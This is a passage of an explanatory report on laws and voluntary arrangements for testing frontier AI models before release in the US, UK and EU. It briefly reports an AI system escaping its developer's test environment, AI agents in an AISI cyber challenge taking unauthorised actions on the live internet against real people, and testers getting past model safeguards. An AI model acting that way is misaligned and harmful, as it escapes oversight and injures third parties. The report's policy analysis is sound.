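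Obernolte introduced a more focused bill seven weeks later, on 23 July, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Another supporter, Erin Houchin of Indiana, linked the bill to the news, saying in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week.

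The House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning. A Commerce Department official could raise this threshold but not lower it. A developer that reached the same capabilities with less computation would therefore have no obligations under the bill, however dangerous its model.

Section 4(d) is the part of the bill that affects an ordinary launch. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new model "before, or concurrently with," deploying it. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions and the results of its risk assessments. The developer can redact trade secrets and security details if it sends the full version to the Commerce Department. Because the section requires only disclosure, it would not delay a launch if the report was ready.

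Two other provisions look more like licensing. Large developers (those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years) could not develop or deploy a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. But the statement lists only details such as the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to reject it on safety grounds. The penalty for operating without one is $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of that size.

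Developers with at least $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would also have to hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation. This organisation would judge whether the company's precautions were adequate and report at least every six months. Developers could release models without its approval, and could launch several between reports. However, if the organisation found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

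Under section 8, the Secretary could then suspend the model on a preliminary determination that a catastrophic risk was present or impending. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack without human oversight. The power covers development and internal use as well as deployment, so the Secretary could issue the order before launch.

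Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on 1 March, the day a developer planned to release its model. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order could last until 15 April. A final order issued that day, based on a full written finding, could last another 90 days, until 14 July. The Secretary could renew it on a fresh finding. The developer could not challenge the order in court until it became final, except on constitutional grounds. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

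The same section would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the president, could use any other means to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that received another kind of order on those grounds could ask a court to set it aside. The government had intervened in model releases that June, so companies had a reason to want this limit even if they disliked the new power.

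The bill drew praise from people who had disliked the June draft. In a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay on the bill, was less favorable because the sponsors had dropped the June draft's protections for whistleblowers. The new bill would let employees report an incident to the Commerce Department in confidence but would not stop their employer from firing them.

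Trahan published a summary of an updated version on 19 November and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service.

### Blocking powers and waiting periods in the Senate

The majority leader, John Thune, was working with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill that would control releases more directly, by letting the government block certain advanced models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge a block in federal court. Developers would also owe a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. These terms come from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based mainly on Senate aides.

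The negotiators had published no text, and they still disagreed about how strong the power to block models should be and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must make developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The effect on release dates would depend largely on these details. If the government had to test every advanced model before deciding whether to block it, the bill would come close to requiring approval before release. Most releases would go ahead on schedule if officials could act only on existing evidence of danger.

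In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would have set up tests of frontier models before deployment, according to IAPP's *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*. His September bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

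Anthropic had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that would have made it much harder for the government to block a model. Politico published the bill on 16 October. The Next Web reported that the government could block a model under it only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft, by contrast, the company would have to go to court to undo a block. Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

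The table applies the 2026 proposals to a developer whose hosted model is ready for the public on 1 March.

| Proposal | Main provision affecting release | Launch in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | Publish a risk framework | 1 March |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish a report on the model by launch | 1 March, unless the Secretary of Commerce suspends it |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | Government may block an unsafe model | 1 March, unless the government blocks it or must test it first |
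| Warner's September bill | Give a federal board 45 days' access | 15 April, or 1 March if access began by 15 January |
| Anthropic's draft | Government may ask a court to block a model | 1 March, unless the court agrees |

Warner's bill is the only one in the table that would clearly require a minimum period before every covered release. A company could avoid a delay by giving access early, but this would be harder if it wanted to keep improving its model until the last week, particularly if the board treated the improved version as a new model and restarted the period.

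Hawley and Blumenthal were also still pursuing legislation, and in mid-September they pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. In a newspaper article on 29 September, Hawley argued that, for national security reasons, frontier models should have to be tested before deployment.

### Cruz blocks Warner's bill

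By late September the Senate was about to leave Washington for the election campaign. On the morning of 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. Warner went to the Senate floor that day and asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, which did not yet have a number.

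Warner said he had pared the bill down as far as possible. He claimed that no member he had spoken to, in either party, doubted the need to act. He also said that if Congress got safety wrong, it might never get to other problems, such as jobs and liability for what AI agents do. Brian Schatz of Hawaii, a cosponsor, doubted that AI companies would regulate themselves at the expense of their share price while preparing for what he called the biggest public offerings in history.

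Cruz objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said he shared the safety concerns but the bill gave too much authority to the new board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges". According to Roll Call, he also said that a federal standard had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, that the United States was in a race with China, and that Congress should not legislate hastily or in a closed manner.

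Cruz's procedural complaint had some merit, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a regulator with enforceable powers without a committee vote or amendments. But Cruz chaired the committee that could have considered such a bill in the usual way. He had cancelled its session on AI legislation, planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on children's safety, and he was also negotiating in private.

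The objection about judges is more substantial because it concerns whether developers or the public should bear the risk of a mistake. A board that can hold a model back while it investigates will delay the developer needlessly if it is wrong, but making it persuade a judge first exposes the public to a dangerous model if the court is slow. As Roll Call describes it, Warner's bill required access before release but did not say that a launch would need the board's permission. Cruz may have been more worried about the board's power to set enforceable standards.

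That same day, several AI executives and President Trump signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, promised "steady hands at the wheel" but no legislation. Two days later, Warner said he would keep pushing the AI safety bill and expected Congress to stay away until after the election on 3 November (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

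### Overriding state laws

A federal law can override state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption. Disagreement over how far a federal AI law should do this has delayed legislation at least as much as any disagreement about testing. In 2025, Cruz tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. By April 2026, other attempts had also failed (Axios, *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*, 2026).

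The June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but left states free to regulate how people use them. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general would keep a role in enforcement. Brad Carson, whose group had campaigned against preemption, replied that this would turn a floor for state protections into a federal ceiling, according to Roll Call. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it overrode state law so broadly that passing it unchanged would do more harm than good.

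The July bill is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still pass laws of general application, protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. However, the override has no expiry date. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the frontier laws of the same three states as the override's target.

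The federal bill would also bar states from requiring developers to obtain certification or "other approval" as a condition of releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. No state could therefore introduce an approval rule of the kind Marcus described in 2023, although the bill contains no such rule itself.

Section 9 also has a timing problem. It would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have a year to publish their risk frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts read the section as its sponsors do, existing state duties would stop before some of the federal replacements began. *Congress moves at tech pace* raises the related worry that the federal rules might not survive review after Congress had already displaced the state ones. The sponsors could reduce both risks fairly easily by letting each state duty continue until its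 federal equivalent was in force.

Obernolte and Cruz have a reasonable case for uniform rules. A model released over the internet reaches every state at once, so the strictest state can in practice set the rules for the whole country, and fifty different reporting forms would not make anyone safer. Their case is weaker when the federal rule does less than the state laws it replaces. States and courts did more than Congress to restrain social platforms over two decades, so opponents have reason to doubt that Congress would later fix a weak AI law.

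Republicans disagree among themselves too. Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming said that even colleagues who accept some preemption cannot agree on how much (quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, 2026). Democrats generally want stricter rules, but *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found divisions within both parties.

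### What January 2027 may change

Schatz had wanted Congress to take up AI in the weeks between the election and the new year. By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of these bills. Any of them, including H.R. 9925, will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will then have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won the midterm elections, and a new majority can choose committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote. It could give a bill like Warner's the hearings and amendments that Cruz said it lacked. A bill requiring access to models before release is therefore more likely to reach a vote in 2027 than it was in September, while a broad override of state law is probably less likely to.

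But even in the minority, Cruz could block a request for unanimous consent. Most bills also need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats would need Republican support. Trump can veto whatever passes, and when reporters asked him on 29 September why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The most likely bargain may be that Republicans accept some compulsory testing and Democrats accept a narrow override of state law. The FRONTIER Act already includes such an override, but its July text does not require government testing before a release.

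## The 2023 White House order and the Bletchley summit: reporting and voluntary testing

President Biden's White House acted while senators were still discussing what an AI law might contain. It asked companies for voluntary commitments, which needed no legislation, and then used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to demand information from them. The British government, which had no suitable statute, invited ministers and the leading developers to a summit at Bletchley Park and obtained something close to a promise that officials could test new models before release.

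### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, 233 days after ChatGPT's launch, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI, joined on 12 September.

In their first commitment, the companies promised "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They would test by red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something harmful. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance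 Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists the areas to test as misuse, societal risks and national security, including biological and cyber threats.

The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that an accompanying document limited the companies' testing promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so it did not cover a model that only matched GPT-4. For the models it did cover, the companies did not agree to a minimum length of testing, a result that would count as a failure, or a role for government testers. Each company would choose its own outside experts and decide whether the results justified delaying a release.

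The commitments set no penalty for breaking them. JD Supra's *Tech Giants Pledge Responsible AI* calls them non-binding, and an Associated Press report, PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable. The one possible legal route was the FTC's general ban on deceptive practices, which the agency had used against Facebook and which can cover a public promise that a company fails to keep. But it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise this vague, and the FTC does not appear to have tried. In practice, a company that skipped the tests risked bad publicity and anger from the White House.

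### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, 334 days after ChatGPT's launch. A president cannot create new duties for private companies by executive order alone, so Biden based the reporting requirement on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information from companies for that purpose.

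Section 4.2 of the order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to start requiring reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a large, widely applicable model that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Its examples included helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with these abilities qualified even if its developer had added safeguards to block them.

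Developers can't easily tell before training whether a model will fit that description, so the order also set a provisional numerical test. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own criteria, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough internal networking.

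The model and cluster thresholds are roughly consistent, because a cluster of exactly the reportable size could train a reportable model in about a month. Running at its theoretical maximum, the cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. At 40% of the maximum, which is closer to what developers achieve, it would take about 29 days.

Section 4.2 required a developer to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that work against sophisticated attackers. The developer also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how the weights were protected, the results of red-team tests, and what it had done in response to those results. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, the developer had to report the results of any tests it had run for certain dangers, such as biological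 weapons and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not require those tests, so a developer that had not tested for a danger had no results to report.

The reports went only to the government and were due "on an ongoing basis", so officials could learn about a model months before its launch. But developers did not have to file a report a set number of days before launch or wait for a reply. If the results alarmed officials, section 4.2 gave them no power to delay or block the release. They would have had to persuade the company or use another law.

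The duty to report was still binding, because under the Defense Production Act a court can punish a wilful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. On 29 January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel developers to report. That was about 14 months after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the FTC's first order against Facebook came eight and a half years after Facebook's launch. This comparison probably makes the White House look better than it should, because no existing model reached the reporting threshold. Some developers may have reported plans for larger models, but the government did not publish what it received.

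Critics questioned the order's legal basis. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply-chain and production crises, and that Biden had stretched it to regulate AI. The administration's best answer was that it had asked only for information, which the act expressly allows the government to collect. No court ruled on the question. The dispute helps to explain why the order did not require companies to seek permission, which would have been much more legally doubtful than requiring reports.

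### The 2024 reporting rule and the revocation

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule. Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any purchase of a large computing cluster, planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send questions on topics such as security and test results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. Like the order, the proposed rule did not require companies to wait before releasing a model.

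The public could comment until 11 October, less than four weeks before the presidential election. The bureau never issued a final version. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Commerce's duty to collect the reports had lasted 358 days, and there is no public record of a penalty.

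The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3 was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which probably made it the first model above the order's reporting threshold. It was released in February 2025, four weeks after the order was revoked. Biden's officials had written a rule for models that did not yet exist, which is unusually early for a regulator. But because they had used an executive order, the next president could cancel it with a signature, which is much easier than undoing a statute such as Section 230.

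### Bletchley

Two days after Biden signed the order, about 150 representatives of governments, companies and other organisations met at Bletchley Park for the first AI Safety Summit. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, had said the week before that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", but also that Britain would not rush to regulate. He reconciled the two positions by relying on government testing without a law.

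The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They said that frontier developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and should meet it partly through testing. The declaration did not require testing before release, and it left each country free to choose its own approach.

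The agreement on pre-release testing came from a smaller meeting on the second day. Ten countries and the EU took part, but China did not. The companies there included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants recognised that tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". They set no deadline and did not say what access testers should have or what would happen if a model performed badly. The same document announced the UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI).

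British officials and politicians later described this agreement in stronger terms. The summit chair's summary (UK government, 2023) said that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. Ministers told the UK Parliament that companies had committed to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing". By May 2024 a committee of MPs, in a statement carried by Wired-Gov, was describing an agreement that developers "would submit new models to the AI Safety Institute". An MP who had read only the committee's version would reasonably have thought that a company that withheld a model from the institute was breaking its word, though the company could have cited the original statement to deny this.

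Another part of the statement, which became important in 2026, described a growing role for governments in evaluating models "developed within their countries" and plans for them to share the results with other countries where the models would be available. On this reading, the United States was mainly responsible for testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and Britain would depend on cooperation.

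### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including China's Zhipu AI and most of the leading American developers. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and to explain how it would keep risks below that level. If no safeguard could do so, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

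These commitments went beyond the 2023 promises because they stated a consequence for a bad test result. But each company chose the threshold, ran or arranged the tests, interpreted the results and could rewrite its policy. The signatories were supposed to publish their policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but several missed that date. The evaluation group METR later counted 12 companies with published policies.

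The governments in Paris paid much less attention to pre-release testing. About 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, JD Vance, said the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same week. The February 2026 summit in New Delhi concentrated on adoption and access, and companies made new commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and testing models in more languages. Just after returning from India, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told a UK parliamentary committee that the central question at the summit was how to treat adoption and innovation "in sync with" trust, security and safety.

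None of these later meetings added a rule about when a company could release a model. The Bletchley and Seoul promises remained in place, but any real progress on testing came from direct arrangements between developers and government institutes.

### What the institutes tested

Voluntary testing went badly in its first months. Politico reported in April 2024 that AISI had failed to get access to several leading developers' models before launch. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Computer Weekly reported that the MPs' committee raised the same concern and asked the next government to name developers that did not submit their models. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, the committee also wanted to know whether AISI had ever requested changes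 to a model.

Access then improved. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024. The Biden administration had announced a US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley summit and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after public release. The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and turned its attention towards national security and competition with China. In May 2026 CAISI signed further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

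In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested the biological, cyber and software development abilities of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They also tested Claude's safeguards, which the American team got past in most cases using methods that were already public. Anthropic released the upgraded model on 22 October, and the institutes published their report four weeks later. The company could have acted on the findings before launch, but customers and other governments could not have known about them.

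Neither institute has regularly published how long it had to test each model. In their joint reports, the institutes warned that testers had limited time and resources. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days to assess its latest models, down from months previously. Shorter tests may be adequate if testers can reuse their methods, but new dangers may take longer to find than familiar ones.

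Testers sometimes get better access than the public. The AI Security Institute tests models with some safety filters disabled and with access to the open internet, according to its *Incident Report*. Removing filters helps testers see what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given the two governments' testers details of their defences that ordinary users cannot see.

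Some of this testing led companies to change their systems. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session. CAISI had seen the product early but found the flaws after release, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic said that weaknesses found by AISI and CAISI led it to redesign part of its safeguards. These results support government testing more strongly than any summit declaration does, but they do not show that a launch had to wait for it.

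From 2023 to 2025, no developer and neither institute appears to have publicly attributed a later release date to government test results. A company could have postponed a launch by a week to fix a flaw without telling anyone. CAISI's tests of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026 were different because the US government was by then also intervening directly in releases.

### Late access, and no access

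The clearest dispute over timing concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told *Time* magazine that it had shared the model with AISI, but only after the March release. Google had called that release experimental. The label should not have mattered much, because the public could already use the model, but it shows how easily a company can argue about when the commitments apply.

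Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 to approved partners only, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company gave the model to American organisations for vetting but not to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI did test OpenAI's Astra model, which OpenAI released two days after Mythos 5.1 and classed as having a "critical" level of cyber capability.

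The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them, according to a Politico report of 24 September relayed by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models, and gave as a reason that "they're American companies". The request is fairly close to the division of labour in the Bletchley statement. But the statement also envisaged tests before deployment and cooperation between governments, and Mythos 5.1 had already reached customers without a British test.

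Seventeen days after the first report, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Developers could again give AISI early access without going against the administration's wishes. AISI had no legal means of obtaining the models during the dispute, and it would have none if the White House made the request again.

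### For and against voluntary testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is that it started quickly. AISI had access to an unreleased Claude model less than eight months after the Bletchley summit, while Britain's Online Safety Act took almost six years to go from published plans to its first safety duties. An institute can also change its tests whenever models change, and models change quickly. In *Artificial intelligence update*, his September statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

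Supporters also argue that companies will be more open with a partner than with a regulator. Developers have given AISI models without their usual safeguards, and their lawyers might object if the same officials could later fine the company. This is plausible, but it is not a decisive reason to keep testing voluntary. Drug companies give regulators large amounts of confidential data because they cannot sell a medicine otherwise. A law could also separate the testers from the officials who impose penalties.

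Even a government that can compel companies to hand over dangerous models needs people who can test them safely, and AISI, one of the best-resourced institutes, has had trouble doing so. In July 2026 it gave AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) a cybersecurity challenge and ran it 122 times. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

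The objection to voluntary testing is that it depends on the company's consent at every stage. The company decides when to provide a model and what to do about the results, although in the autumn of 2026 its home government also had a say. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company has cooperated. The Trump administration finalised a new voluntary testing framework in August 2026 under Executive Order 14409 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The White House and several developers then released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed it as a step towards self-regulation but noted that it left other questions unanswered.

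Some of the companies that signed the July 2023 commitments, including Microsoft, no longer think promises are enough. In December 2026, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law". Microsoft has a commercial interest in such tests because it can bear their cost more easily than a small rival can. But it proposes to limit them to models at the "true frontier", which few small companies could afford to build.

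### The British bill that never came

Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised to put requirements on the most powerful models. The new government repeated this aim in that month's King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans. That autumn, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said he would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn AISI into an independent statutory body. The government planned to consult on a bill but kept postponing it, partly because of the new US administration and a dispute over AI and copyright.

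By July 2025 the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). IBM had asked the US Senate for much the same approach in 2023, which would not delay a model's release.

The incidents of 2026 reopened the question of AI legislation in Britain. In September, Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward a bill to ban the development of superintelligent AI in the country, but such bills rarely become law without government support. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. The same month, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported plans for changes to legislation and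 a new incident response, which fell well short of the law Labour had promised.

In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, identified ten gaps, including the lack of powers to obtain models, require evidence of safety before release and stop deployment. The MPs said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the government and the company assess a model differently.

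A new law would have limits, as the committee recognised, because most of the leading models are developed by companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could still make testing a condition of offering a hosted model to British customers. A developer might respond by launching later in Britain than elsewhere, as Meta did with Threads in the EU, and the British government would have to decide whether to accept the delay. The condition would achieve little for downloadable weights published abroad.

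Andy Burnham, who became prime minister earlier in 2026, told senior MPs on 30 November that humans must always retain control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He proposed four principles, including independent verification. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reported the next day that he had not committed to new laws. More than three years after Bletchley, a developer could still release a frontier model in Britain without showing it to AISI.

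## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, 588 days before ChatGPT launched. But the draft had no rules for the kind of model behind ChatGPT.

### How general-purpose models entered the text

The 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by its use. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. A model that could do thousands of tasks did not clearly fit into these categories. If a bank built a lending tool on such a model, the tool would count as high-risk, but the model's developer would generally have no duties. IBM recommended dividing responsibility in much the same way to the US Senate in 2023.

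EU laws need the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments. The governments were already discussing whether the law should cover general-purpose systems before ChatGPT's launch. A Council draft in November 2021 would have left these systems largely outside the law, but France, which chaired the Council in early 2022, proposed covering them. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's launch, but the timing was a coincidence, since the negotiations had lasted for months. The position would have applied some of the requirements for high-risk systems to general-purpose systems that customers might put to high-risk uses, once the Commission had worked out how.

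ChatGPT had a clearer influence on the Parliament. In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha links the Act's addition of general-purpose models to the rapid spread of generative AI. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to impose separate duties on developers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others adapt to many purposes. Developers would have had to register each model in an EU database and reduce foreseeable risks before putting it on the market.

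These duties nearly disappeared in the final negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to publish descriptions of their models and follow codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They argued that the risk lies in how people use AI, so the law should regulate applications. They also had companies to protect, as Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg were trying to catch up with American rivals. Supporters of binding rules replied that self-regulation would pass the burden to smaller firms that build products on these models but cannot inspect or correct them.

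The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Developers of all general-purpose models would have fairly light documentation duties, and developers of the few most powerful models would have heavier ones. The three governments did not get self-regulation, but the deal left much of the detail to a code of practice that companies would help shape.

### The timetable

The Act took effect in stages, most of which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* sets out.

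| Event | Date | Days after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | −588 |
| Political agreement | 8 December 2023 | 373 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 610 |
| Duties begin for new general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 976 |
| Commission's enforcement powers begin | 2 August 2026 | 1,341 |
| Deadline for models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | 1,706 |

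The first binding duty dates from 2025 or 2026, depending on whether a duty must be enforceable to count as binding. Developers had a legal obligation from August 2025, but the Commission, the sole enforcer of this part of the Act, could not fine them or order changes until August 2026. Even the later date is only 3.7 years after ChatGPT's launch, whereas the Digital Services Act began to apply to large platforms 19.6 years after Facebook's launch.

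The 2027 deadline for older models will probably matter little for hosted ones, since developers will have replaced most of them by then. It matters more for models that people can download and keep running, such as DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's Llama 4, both released in early 2025.

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's rules for both high-risk uses and general-purpose models. The Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed postponing the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The proposal led to the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026.

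The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* records that the amendment delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into regulated products. The amendment also banned AI tools that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It left the duties on general-purpose models in place, and the Commission received its enforcement powers six days later, as planned. The rules that lawmakers added after ChatGPT's release therefore apply more than two years before the high-risk rules in the original draft.

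### What developers must do

A developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request. It must also explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer outside the EU must first appoint a representative there. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model falls into the more dangerous class.

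That class is the "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, a law firm's copy of the text, a model belongs to it if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. The Act presumes that a model has high impact capabilities if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can change this threshold without a new law, which makes the Act more flexible than the FRONTIER Act in the US House, whose threshold officials could raise but not lower.

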